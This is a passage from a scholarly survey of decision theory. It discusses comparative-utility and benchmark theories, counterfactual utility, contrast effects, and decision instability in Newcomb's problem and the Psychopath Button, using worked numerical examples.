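Without the cinema, the beach scores 9 − 5 = 4 in sun and 0 − 5 = −5 in rain, which averages −0.5. The museum scores −4 and 5, which averages 0.5, so she should go to the museum. Adding the cinema raises the value of the best alternative to the museum in rain from 0 to 5, so the museum's score in rain falls from 5 to 0 and its average falls to −2. The beach still averages −0.5, so she should now go to the beach.

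This result doesn't depend on the museum and the cinema being tied in rain. If the cinema were worth only 3 in rain, the museum's average would fall to −1, which is still below −0.5.

In each state, the best act's score is its lead over the second-best act, and every other act's score is the negative of its regret. Expected comparative utility therefore ranks acts by their expected utility plus their expected lead. Adding the cinema leaves the museum's expected utility unchanged but removes its lead in rain.

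With the cinema included, all three scores are negative. Robert wants any act that someone ought to choose to have a score of at least zero, so his final measure takes an act's expected comparative utility and subtracts the highest expected comparative utility among its alternatives. The beach then scores 1.5, the museum −1.5 and the cinema −4, which is the same order as before.

The theory always agrees with expected utility when there are only two acts, but when there are more, it favours acts that are best in some state over compromises that are best in none. In one of Robert's examples, Alice is going for a walk and thinks sun and rain are equally likely.

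| | Sun | Rain | Expected utility | ECU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho and boots | 2 | 10 | 6 | −3 |
| Umbrella and boots | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Umbrella and running shoes | 6 | 6 | 6 | −4 |
| Boots only | 8 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Running shoes only | 10 | 2 | 6 | −3 |

The umbrella and boots have the highest expected utility, but under Robert's theory Alice should take either the poncho and boots or just her running shoes. Avoiding compromises can lose more expected utility than this. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, and one act yields 100 in sun and 0 in rain, another yields 0 in sun and 100 in rain, and a third yields 60 either way. Each gamble has an expected comparative utility of (40 − 100)/2 = −30, and the safe act has −40. The theory therefore ranks a gamble with an expected utility of 50 above a certain 60, even though these utilities already reflect the person's attitude to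 risk.

### Why the best alternative might matter

Robert doesn't deny that Alice should prefer the umbrella and boots. He accepts expected utility as the measure of rational preference, but argues that what we ought to choose can differ from what we rationally prefer. This position is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, explains preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy.

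Robert's argument begins with choices under certainty. Suppose an act is worth 100 and every alternative is worth −100. In a second choice, the same act is worth 100 and every alternative is worth 99. Robert thinks the act is more worthy of choice in the first case, because any alternative would be worth 200 less instead of 1 less. The act's regret is zero in both cases, so regret doesn't reflect this difference. Regret is also zero for each of two acts that tie for best, so it doesn't distinguish an act we must choose from one we merely may choose.

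To extend this to uncertainty, Robert uses what the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood calls Gandalf's principle, though Wedgwood compares acts with a different benchmark. The name comes from the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, who says that we have to decide only what to do with the time we have been given. According to the principle, someone choosing between acts doesn't need to know whether she is in a pleasant or an unpleasant state, only how the acts compare within each state. Robert concludes that we should find each act's comparative utility in every state and average these values, weighted by probability.

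The principle is plausible, but expected utility already satisfies it. The difference in expected utility between the beach and the museum is the average of their differences in sun and in rain: 0.5 × (9 − 5) + 0.5 × (0 − 5) = −0.5. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares every pair of acts in this way. It agrees with expected utility in problems with finitely many states whose probabilities don't depend on the act, and it can help when expected utilities are infinite. For example, if a game has an infinite expected payoff, a second game that always pays one unit more is better by one unit. Robert claims the same advantage for his theory, but relative expectation theory provides it without giving the best act a bonus.

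So the case for his theory depends on whether we should use the best alternative as the benchmark. He is right that more is at stake in a choice when the alternatives are terrible, but this doesn't show that the gap between two acts should depend on a third. In another of his examples, one act is worth 5 and another 1. Their comparative utilities differ by 8 if the remaining acts are all worth 1, and by 4 if one of them is worth 5 or more. He thinks this makes comparative utility a more discriminating measure than utility. However, a person who chooses the first act over the second gains 4 in both cases, and it is hard to see why that gain should count double when the remaining acts are bad. Under certainty this doesn't affect her choice, because the act with the highest utility still has the highest score. Under uncertainty she has to add such gaps across states, and the extra weight can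 change what she chooses.

Robert also argues that someone who faces the same choice many times will almost certainly accumulate more comparative utility by maximising its expected value each time. He conjectures that his rule and expected utility always recommend the same acts in long sequences of independent, identical choices. Alice's walk seems to be a counterexample. If she takes a thousand such walks, his rule recommends the poncho or the running shoes every time, for a total utility of about 6,000, while the umbrella and boots would give her about 6,500. She would accumulate more comparative utility by following his rule, but only someone who already accepted the theory would care more about that than about total utility.

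### Duplicates, daggers and money pumps

The philosopher Paul Bartha objected that small changes to the list of acts can reverse the theory's recommendation. In his first example, a person presses either a green or a red button. The theory favours red, but it favours green if we count pressing red with the right finger and pressing red with the left finger as separate acts.

Robert replies that we should describe every act equally finely. Following the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, he takes an option to be a set of acts that a person could intentionally perform together and to which she could add no other act. Pressing green then also has a left-finger and a right-finger version, and pressing red again ranks highest.

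But this reply is a problem for the theory itself. If every act has a duplicate with the same utilities, no act has a higher utility than its best alternative, and the theory ranks acts exactly as expected utility does. Suppose the woman can set off for the beach, the museum or the cinema with either foot first. The beach now scores 0 in sun and −5 in rain, which averages −2.5, while the museum scores −4 and 0, which averages −2, so she should go to the museum after all. Most real acts can be performed in many almost identical ways, so if we describe them as finely as Robert proposes, his theory will seldom differ much from expected utility.

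Bartha then offered an example in which only one act has a near-duplicate. An assassin has poison and a dagger, and may find his target at any of three equally likely venues.

| | Venue 1 | Venue 2 | Venue 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 12 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dagger | 3 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Larger dagger | 3 | 11 | 12 | 8.67 |

The theory favours the dagger over the poison, but favours the poison once the agent notices that his kit also contains a slightly larger dagger. Robert admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that his argument supports it and that critics are confusing preference with choice-worthiness. This defence is weak, since Bartha's example is evidence that something in the argument has gone wrong.

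Someone could also manipulate a decision by inventing extra options. Robert suggests ignoring outcomes with very small probabilities, so that an invented option can't change the result through an extremely unlikely prize. This doesn't help in the cinema example, where sun and rain each have a probability of 1/2.

He also denies that a trader could exploit someone who follows his theory. According to Robert, money pumps exploit choices based on preferences, and his agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms. But a trader makes money from what people do, whatever they prefer. Suppose the woman has a museum ticket, and a trader offers to exchange it for a trip to the beach or the cinema, for a fee worth 0.1 in utility. The beach now scores −0.6 and keeping her ticket scores −1.9, so she pays for the beach. The trader then withdraws the cinema and offers to give back the museum ticket for another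 0.1. With only two options left, she follows expected utility and pays again. She ends up with her original ticket and 0.2 less utility.

A person who foresaw this might refuse to let the trader mention the cinema. But Robert values a menu by the highest expected utility on it, which is 5 with or without the cinema. His agent therefore has no reason to keep the cinema off the menu, even though its presence leads her to choose an act worth only 4.5. The guest at Sen's tea party could reply that he minds taking the largest slice, but the woman's utilities already include everything she minds about the cinema.

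### What the other acts would have produced

The case for taking the alternatives into account is stronger when they bear on something the agent cares about, such as whether she has harmed someone. Suppose a physician must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. Some patients would survive with either, some with neither, some only with the drug, and some only with the standard treatment. If a patient dies after taking the drug, the physician may think the death is worse if the standard treatment would have saved the patient than if neither would have.

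Koch and colleagues represent such concerns with a counterfactual utility u(*d*; *y*₀, *y*₁), where *d* is the decision, *y*₀ is what the standard treatment would produce and *y*₁ is what the drug would produce. To axiomatise it, they apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with the same four conditions, to preferences among probability distributions over all combinations of *d*, *y*₀ and *y*₁.

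They then consider further conditions that would simplify the utility. One requires the physician to ignore what the other treatment would have done. If she gives otherwise similar patients the same treatment in two situations and the same proportion survive, she must be indifferent between the situations. Adding this condition reduces counterfactual utility to ordinary utility, which depends only on the decision and what actually happens.

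A weaker condition requires the physician to be indifferent between the two situations only if each treatment has the same survival rate in both. She may then care how many patients the other treatment would have saved, but not whether they are the same patients her chosen treatment saved. Her utility must be additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms for each treatment's result.

The difference matters because a medical trial can't observe the same patient under both treatments. Suppose half of all patients survive with a drug and half survive with the standard treatment. The survivors may be the same patients in both cases, so that the drug makes no difference to anyone. Or the drug may save everyone who would have died with the standard treatment and kill everyone who would have survived with it. The trial results would be the same either way. A physician who wants to avoid harm cares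 very much which is true, so even a perfect trial may not give her enough information to choose a treatment. Additive utilities avoid this problem, but with only two treatments they always lead to the same decisions as some ordinary utility, so the concern about harm that motivated counterfactual utility makes no difference. With three or more treatments, additive utilities can lead to decisions that no ordinary utility would.

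The axioms also require the physician to compare situations she could never choose between, such as giving the drug to one population and the standard treatment to a healthier one. Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries, discussed earlier, raise a similar difficulty. Koch and colleagues reply that some people do face such choices, for example when they can afford to introduce a policy in only one city.

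### Consistency across menus

Coherent preferences over these longer descriptions don't guarantee consistent choices from menus of acts. Koch and colleagues give an example with three independent lotteries, which we can think of as treatments that add healthy years to a patient's life. Treatment A adds 2, 4 or 9 years, B adds 1, 6 or 8, and C adds 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. Suppose a physician wants the treatment most likely to do better than the alternative. A does better than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B does better than C in five, and C does better than A in five. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Whichever treatment she would choose from all three, she would switch to another if the third were unavailable, so she can't satisfy contraction consistency.

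Like the redescriptions that made transitivity empty, the longer descriptions remove the cycle. But here the same utility function applies to every pair, so we can still use it to predict her choices, although it doesn't help her decide which treatment is best.

For choices between two acts, Koch and colleagues restate earlier results about regret to show exactly which utilities rule out cycles, however the results of the acts are correlated. If it makes no difference which act we list first, the utility must have the form

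u(*d*; *y*₀, *y*₁) = w(*y*) + h(*y*₀, *y*₁)

where *y* is the result of the chosen act, and h stays the same if we swap *y*₀ and *y*₁. Since h doesn't depend on which act she chooses, it cancels out when she compares them, and she chooses as if she had the ordinary utility w.

If results are measured in utility, linear regret has this form, with w(*y*) = *y* and h = −max(*y*₀, *y*₁). Robert's score for two acts also has this form, with w(*y*) = 2*y* and h = −(*y*₀ + *y*₁). Bell's formula does not, which is why it allows cycles. Pairwise choices are therefore sure to be consistent only if they do not depend on what the other act would have produced.

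The other way to ensure consistency is to fix a list of acts in advance and count what all of them would have produced, even when some are unavailable. Each act then has one expected value, and someone who picks the act with the highest value from every menu satisfies contraction consistency. In the day-out example, once the cinema is on the list, the woman goes to the beach even if the cinema is closed.

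Her choices then depend on the list instead of the menu. In an example from Koch and colleagues, adding an act with a 1/4 chance of success to the list makes a person choose *a* over *b*, while adding one with a 3/4 chance makes her choose *b* over *a*, even though neither added act is on her menu. This may make sense if the list records something she cares about, such as what patients at other hospitals can expect. But if the physician wants to avoid harming her patients, she will usually compare a treatment with what she could have done instead, so choices that vary with the menu may better express what she values.

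### When comparison distorts judgement

So far we have assumed that a person knows how good each outcome is before she compares them. Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, argues that comparing outcomes can distort her judgement of them. In his example, Chad has to choose between his stable, mundane marriage and a new relationship. When he considers each on its own, only the marriage appeals to him. When he compares them, the new relationship seems delightfully quirky, so he chooses it. Once the marriage is over, he has nothing mundane to contrast the new relationship with, and it loses its appeal.

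Psychologists have found many such contrast effects, in which one object changes how people judge another. Jian explains how they could reverse a preference. Suppose a snobbish buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. A Jaguar doesn't seem expensive enough to him on its own, but it does beside a very cheap Kia. He might like the Kia on its own, because it is roomy and uses little fuel, and still choose the Jaguar when he compares them. In the attraction effect, a decoy distorts the comparison between two other options. Here the distortion comes from one of the two cars he is comparing, so he can't avoid it by ignoring irrelevant alternatives.

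The usual tests of consistency would not detect this distortion either. If Chad could also leave both partners, he might rank the relationship first, the marriage second and being alone third whenever he compared them. His preferences would then be complete and transitive, and his choices could satisfy contraction consistency. Jian thinks this is a problem for the orthodox view that rational choice should rest on comparisons between outcomes. Chad's comparison rests on a distorted judgement, and it tends to leave him disenchanted with what he chose.

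If Chad foresaw the disenchantment, he could include it in the outcomes and would probably stay married. Jian therefore confines his argument to people who don't know that their judgement will change, and considers two replies for the orthodox view.

One reply is to count only idealised comparisons. These would have to be free of distorted judgements as well as consistent, since Chad's ranking shows that consistency isn't enough. But many philosophers think that a rational choice has to make sense from the person's actual point of view, even if that point of view is mistaken, and staying married wouldn't make sense to Chad when he chooses. We could instead rely on something more basic than his judgements of outcomes, such as how he will feel, since he can't be mistaken about a feeling while he has it. He can still be wrong about what he will feel later, and the standard axioms govern preferences,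 not feelings. The same contrast effects can also influence preferences among separate features, such as a car's price and size. Jian nevertheless thinks that a defender might overcome these difficulties.

The other reply is that nothing is wrong with Chad's choice. It made sense to him at the time, and he will still prefer the relationship whenever he compares it with the marriage he gave up. Jian answers that a distorted judgement is still a worse basis for choice, even if acting on it is not irrational. Chad's disenchantment may also lead to a new preference, such as wanting to undo his decision, just as the buyer might pay a little to get rid of the Jaguar. And if Chad has to keep thinking of his former marriage to enjoy his relationship, he is evaluating his present situation by comparing it with an option he no longer has. Many philosophers think rational people should ignore such options,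 as they should ignore sunk costs.

Jian doesn't claim to have refuted either reply, and his cases are hypothetical. The experiments he relies on show that contrast affects judgements, which makes cases like Chad's possible without showing how common they are. Judging options separately can also mislead people. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to value one or both of two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the comparison improved their judgement. Chad's comparison misleads him because the contrast with his marriage will disappear when he chooses, whereas the larger dictionary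 will still have more entries after someone buys it.

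## Judging an act on the supposition that it is chosen

Chad's new relationship lost its appeal only after he had chosen it. But a choice can also affect how good the options look while the agent is still deliberating. When she supposes that she will choose an act, she may learn something about the world, or get used to the idea of having what the act would bring.

Let V(*b*|*a*) be the value of act *b*, judged by the beliefs or the reference point she has on supposing that she chooses *a*. An act *a* is stable if

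V(*a*|*a*) ≥ V(*b*|*a*) for every act *b* on the menu.

After settling on an act, she has reason to change her mind only if the act is unstable, meaning that another act looks better on the supposition that she has chosen it. In most ordinary problems, the supposition makes no difference. For example, deciding to take an umbrella doesn't usually change the chance of rain, so V(*b*|*a*) is the same for every *a*, and the act with the highest expected utility is stable.

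### Newcomb's problem and ratifiability

The best-known problem in which the supposition does matter is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and utility is proportional to money.

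| | Supposing she takes one box | Supposing she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Value of taking both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory ranks each act by V(*a*|*a*), the value the agent would expect on learning that she had chosen it. Taking one box has a value of 1,000,000 and taking both has a value of 1,000, so the theory recommends taking one box. David Lewis complained that this is a way of managing the news, since the money is already in the box or not, and leaving $1,000 behind can't put it there.

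Causal decision theory considers only what an act would bring about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an outcome's probability may depend on the act, but only causally, not merely evidentially. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't affect what is in the opaque box, so she uses her present probabilities for its contents, whichever act she is evaluating. Taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so she should take both.

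In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice must also be ratifiable, meaning stable in the sense above when the supposition changes only the agent's beliefs. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent who supposes that she will do so expects to get $1,000 more from taking both. Taking both is ratifiable, because an agent who supposes that she will do so expects $1,000 from taking both and nothing from taking one. With this requirement, Jeffrey's theory agrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem.

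### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published several counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but not if she has to die for it, and she thinks hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing has a utility of −100 if she is a psychopath and 10 if she isn't, while refraining has a utility of 0. The chance that she is a psychopath is 0.9 given that she presses and 0.02 given that she refrains. On the supposition that she presses, pressing has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89. On the supposition that she refrains, pressing has an expected utility of 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8.

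| | Supposing she presses | Supposing she refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pressing | −89 | 7.8 |
| Value of refraining | 0 | 0 |

Neither act is stable. If she intends to press, she should expect to die, so refraining looks better. If she intends to refrain, she is probably not a psychopath, so pressing looks better.

Under causal decision theory, what she should do depends on how likely she currently thinks it is that she is a psychopath. If that probability is *p*, pressing is worth 10 − 110*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 1/11. Someone who has never thought of herself as a psychopath might put *p* at 0.03. Pressing is then worth 6.7, so she should press. But once she has decided to press, she will think she is probably about to kill herself. Egan and many others find this advice absurd.

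Requiring ratifiability doesn't help, because it rules out refraining as well as pressing. Evidential decision theory recommends refraining, since 0 is greater than −89, but it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who thinks she should take both boxes and refrain from pressing the button needs a different theory.

### Wedgwood's benchmark

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood proposes a theory that combines part of evidential decision theory with part of causal decision theory. Like evidential decision theorists, he evaluates each act using the probabilities the agent would have if she chose it. His argument starts from an analogy with belief. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" may be true, and a person may even have good evidence for it, but it would become false if she believed it. A belief should therefore be judged by how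 probable it is on the supposition that she holds it. Wedgwood thinks that choices are similar, because an act that would turn out well in some circumstances may turn out badly in the circumstances where the agent chooses it.

Like a causal decision theorist, Wedgwood compares acts only within the same state, as Gandalf's principle requires. When there are two acts, his benchmark for each state is the midpoint of their values in that state. An act's comparative value in a state is its value minus the benchmark. The agent should choose the act with the higher expected comparative value, calculated for each act using the probabilities of the states conditional on choosing that act.

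In the Psychopath Button, the benchmark is −50 if she is a psychopath and 5 if she isn't.

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Expected comparative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | 5 | 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 5 = −44.5 |
| Refrain | 50 | −5 | 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × (−5) = −3.9 |

She should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always pays $500 more than the benchmark and taking one always pays $500 less, so she should take both.

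With two acts, the expected comparative value of *a* is half the difference V(*a*|*a*) − V(*b*|*a*). The theory therefore ranks the acts by how far ahead of the alternative each would be if she chose it. In the Psychopath Button, both acts would be behind, refraining by only 7.8 and pressing by 89. If the supposition doesn't affect her beliefs, the theory ranks the two acts by expected utility.

Wedgwood also considers using the best or the worst act in each state as the benchmark. If the benchmark is the best act, an act's score is the negative of its regret. Two acts that would each turn out best if chosen then both score zero, even if one would be best by a wide margin and the other by a narrow one. If the benchmark is the worst act, an act's score is the amount by which it exceeds that act. Two acts that would each turn out worst if chosen then both score zero, even if one of them would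 be a disaster. The midpoint between the best and worst acts takes account of both how far an act leads and how far it falls short.

### Objections to the benchmark theory

The theory can lead an agent to accept much less money than she could have had. In another of Wedgwood's examples, she must take either the left or the right box, and a reliable predictor has filled them as follows.

| | Predictor expected left | Predictor expected right |
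|---|---|---|
| Left box | $100 | $1,000 |
| Right box | $120 | $500 |

If she takes the left box, she gets $100 and misses out on $20. If she takes the right box, she gets $500 and misses out on another $500. The expected comparative values are −10 and −250, so on Wedgwood's view she should take the left box. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, but reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagreed. People who follow his advice here will reliably leave with $400 less than people who ignore it.

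The theory is also difficult to extend to larger menus. The natural benchmark would be the average value of all the available acts, but an agent nearly always has many terrible options, such as giving all her money to a politician she despises. Suppose these pull the average down to about −$100,000 in both states. The left box now scores about $100,100 if she takes it and the right box about $100,500, so the recommendation switches to the right box. Subtracting a benchmark that is about the same in every state makes no difference to the ranking, so the theory ranks acts by V(*a*|*a*), as evidential decision theory does.

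Wedgwood suggests leaving out any act the agent is virtually certain she won't choose and any act that another dominates. He also sketches a version that tries many benchmarks and repeatedly discards acts that do badly on all of them. But which acts she is certain not to choose depends on what she expects to do, so the benchmark could change as she makes up her mind. The theory was supposed to avoid this dependence.

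Even without dreadful options, the theory violates contraction consistency. Wedgwood gives an example with three boxes.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of state 2 if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 | 0.9 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 | 0.9 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 | 0.1 |

If only A and B are available, A scores 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305 and B scores −305, so she takes A. Similar calculations show that she takes B over C and C over A. When all three are available, C dominates A, so she ignores A and takes B. Removing box C would make her switch to A.

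Wedgwood replies that nobody can face both menus at once, and that a theory of choice needs to rank only the options a person actually has. This is true, but the guest at Sen's tea party could explain why a third slice mattered to him. Box C doesn't change what is in the other boxes, or how likely each state is if she takes one of them, so her only reason to switch seems to be the benchmark itself. Causal decision theory may have a similar problem. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a decision in which people who follow the theory appear to violate the same condition, and lose money in the long run as a result. He thinks they can avoid the violation with a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one.

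Rachael Briggs objected to Wedgwood's theory by comparing acts to voters. The agent can rank every act *b* by V(*b*|*a*), its value on the supposition that she chooses *a*, and this ranking is *a*'s ballot. A version of Arrow's theorem then applies to any way of combining the ballots. Wedgwood rejects one of the theorem's conditions, that if every ballot ranks one act above another, the overall ranking must do so too. In his view, all that matters is how strongly each act supports itself. However, the condition gives a simple explanation of why taking one box in Newcomb's problem is a mistake, since both ballots rank taking two boxes first.

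The University of Reading's *Loopy Decisions*, the abstract of a talk, argues that Newcomb's problem counts against Wedgwood's theory and several related ones as much as it does against evidential decision theory. We can see why someone might think so by imagining that a perfect predictor has made act A worth $10 more than B if he expected A, and B worth $1 more than A if he expected B. The agent is 99% sure that she will choose B. By her present beliefs, then, A is almost certainly the worse act, and choosing it can't change what the predictor did. Wedgwood's theory still recommends A, because choosing it would be a sign that it is far better than B. An agent who follows this advice seems to choose A for the news it gives her about how her options compare, much as an agent who follows evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem chooses an act for the news it gives her about how much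 money there is.

### Should advice change as she makes up her mind?

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examined theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. A choice between two acts is self-frustrating if she knows that whichever act she chooses will be worse than the other would have been, and self-reinforcing if she knows it will be better. The Psychopath Button is self-frustrating, at least in expectation, because neither act is stable, whereas both acts are stable in a self-reinforcing choice.

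In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow illustrates a self-frustrating choice with a time traveller who wants to save the library of Alexandria. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn it, and she can stop only one. She knows from history that the library burns, so whichever general she stops, the other must have had the orders.

His example of a self-reinforcing choice concerns values instead of beliefs. Suppose that only the interests of actual people count, and a doctor can fertilise one of two embryos, each of which would have a life worth living. If she fertilises the left embryo, the resulting person's interests count and those of the merely possible person from the right embryo don't, so fertilising the left was better. If she fertilises the right embryo, fertilising the right was better, for the same reason.

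Causal decision theory's advice changes during such deliberations. It implies that the time traveller ought to stop the left general while she expects to stop the right one, but ought to stop the right general once she decides to stop the left one. Gallow objects that if a theory permits an act only until someone chooses it, the permission isn't genuine.

Causal decision theorists can answer that new evidence often changes what a person should do. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the course of deliberation can itself be new evidence. He illustrates this with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. The man flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointments depend on a reliable prediction of where the man will be. Each time he decides on one city, he gains evidence that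 he would be safer in the other.

Brian Skyrms and James Joyce argue that an agent should take this evidence into account before she acts. Suppose the agent with the button thinks she will press it with probability *x*. Her probability of being a psychopath is then 0.9*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*), and pressing is worth 7.8 − 96.8*x*. If *x* is small, pressing looks attractive and she becomes more inclined to press, but that inclination makes pressing look worse. She can stop adjusting when *x* is about 0.08, where pressing and refraining are both worth 0. Joyce thinks she may then pick either.

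So she no longer keeps changing her mind as she deliberates, but she may still press the button, which Egan thought she obviously shouldn't do. In a self-reinforcing choice, an agent's final choice can also depend on her initial inclination. If the doctor starts out inclined towards the left embryo, deliberation will strengthen that inclination.

Harper proposed choosing the best of the ratifiable acts. To ensure that there is one, he allowed mixed acts, such as pressing the button with probability 0.08. Pressing and refraining are equally good on the supposition that the agent chooses this mixture, so she has no reason to abandon it. Weirich (1988) objects that people can't always randomise freely, and develops a more general method that doesn't require randomisation.

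A different response is that a thoughtful agent already has the evidence her act would provide. Perhaps psychopathy leads people to press only by giving them an urge to press, which philosophers call a tickle. If she notices whether she has the urge, pressing gives her no further evidence about whether she is a psychopath. Simon Huttegger used this idea to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb problems. But Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, argues that under a plausible account of the tickle, Huttegger's method gives no definite answer when extended to unstable choices.

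The agent's options might also need a better description. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if what an agent chooses is an intention. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks intentions are not quite the right options either, but gives an example of why the description matters. Suppose someone gets a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. She can't make herself close them unintentionally, so she decides to keep them open. If she did close them, it would therefore probably be unintentional. So she should expect the reward on the supposition that she closes them, but the punishment on the supposition that she chooses to close them. Only the second supposition helps her decide what to do.

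Gallow proves that any theory whose advice never changes in this way must violate the sure thing principle, a close relative of Savage's P2. According to this principle, if an agent can't influence whether an event happens, and two acts are equally good if it doesn't, she should compare them as if she knew that it would. The proof also assumes that an act is irrational if its best result is worse than the worst result of any other act, and that an agent who is neutral about risk can treat an expected amount like a known one.

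An extra detail in the Psychopath Button shows how Wedgwood's theory violates the principle. Suppose a technician usually disconnects the button if he predicts that the agent will press it. The chance that it works is 0.05 if she presses and 0.9 if she refrains, and whether it works gives her no further evidence about whether she is a psychopath. If the button is disconnected, her choice makes no difference. On Wedgwood's theory, she should refrain if she knows that the button works, since pressing is then behind by 89 and refraining by only 7.8. But if she doesn't know, pressing is behind by 0.05 × 89 = 4.45 and refraining by 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02, so the theory implies that she should press.

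That result isn't obviously wrong, since a button she presses is very likely to be harmless. Gallow would rather give up the sure thing principle than accept a theory whose advice changes with her expectations. Others will take his proof as a reason to accept such a theory.

Some critics of causal decision theory use examples with a safe option. In one from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor who wants to frustrate her puts $100 in B if he expects her to take A, $100 in A if he expects her to take B, and $50 in each if he expects her to take the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 between them, so whatever she believes, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope, and people who follow it usually end up with an empty box. Wedgwood's theory recommends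 the envelope. Spencer (2021) also argues in *An argument against causal decision theory* that causal decision theory leads to irrational preferences, based on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle.

Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that causal decision theory recommends a risky option over a safe one only if we assume the agent is risk-neutral. If she thinks each box is equally likely to contain the $100 and dislikes risk enough, she can take the envelope. Causal decision theorists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead reject the intuition that she should choose the safe option. But in the example above, risk aversion can justify taking the envelope only while she is undecided. If she becomes sure that she will take it, she should expect exactly $50 in each box, and even a very risk-averse person prefers $50 to $40.

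*Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends causal decision theory's advice more directly. It argues that the objections to following the theory in very unstable choices, apart from appeals to intuition, are flawed, and that an agent can reasonably follow it even in the Psychopath Button. By contrast, *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats instability as a decisive objection to both causal and evidential decision theory. It proposes functional decision theory, in which an agent supposes that her whole decision procedure has a different result, and that an accurate prediction of it would differ too. Under this theory, the man in Damascus expects to meet Death wherever he goes, so he may as well stay and save the cost of the journey.

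The philosopher Brian Weatherson's argument for a causal theory that requires ratifiability has the premise that someone with only one real choice to make should reach the same answer whether she decides in advance or when she gets to the choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* disputes this premise. In advance, she may be evaluating a whole gamble, including possibilities that never arise, while later she evaluates only what is left of it. Weatherson accepts that violating the premise doesn't expose anyone to a certain loss, so a money pump can't refute those who reject it.

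### Expectations as reference points

So far, supposing that the agent chooses an act has mostly changed her beliefs about the world. It can also change what she regards as a gain or a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge results against a reference point and show loss aversion, meaning that losses affect them more than gains of the same size. Most later researchers took the reference point to be what a person already has.

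In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to have. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will probably feel a loss, even if she earned less before. Missing a concert is worse for someone with a ticket than for someone who never expected to go, although the ticket holder has lost nothing she owned except perhaps the ticket.

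In their model, a person gets ordinary consumption utility from each good and a further sensation of gain or loss. If *c* is what she gets and *r* is her reference point, her utility is

u(*c*|*r*) = Σ [m(*c*ₖ) + μ(m(*c*ₖ) − m(*r*ₖ))]

where the sum is over separate goods *k*, such as mugs and money, and m is the consumption utility of each good. In the simplest version, μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ. The number η is the weight she gives to gains and losses compared with consumption, and λ, which is greater than 1, is her coefficient of loss aversion.

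If she is unsure what she will get, she compares each possible result with each result she expected might happen, then averages. Suppose η is 1, λ is 2 and each dollar has a consumption utility of 1. Someone who expected an equal chance of $0 or $100 but gets $50 has a utility of 50 + 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 2 × 50 = 25. The $50 is a gain compared with $0 and a loss compared with $100, and the loss counts twice as much because λ is 2.

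Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people predict their own behaviour correctly. A plan is a personal equilibrium if a person who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. This is the stability condition from the start of the section, where V(*b*|*a*) is now the utility of *b* when the agent's reference point is the result she expects from *a*.

Suppose a mug is worth 10 to a shopper and costs $10, and that losses count twice as much as gains (again with η = 1 and λ = 2). If she expects to buy it and does, she gets what she expected, for a utility of 10 − 10 = 0. If she expects to buy it but doesn't, she gains $10 and loses a mug, for a utility of 10 − 2 × 10 = −10. She therefore buys the mug if she expects to.

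If she expects not to buy the mug, leaving it in the shop has a utility of 0. Buying it gives her a consumption utility of 10 − 10 = 0, a gain of 10 from getting the mug, and a loss of 2 × 10 from giving up the money. The total is −10, so she doesn't buy it.

| | Supposing she buys it | Supposing she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 0 | −10 |
| Value of not buying | −10 | 0 |

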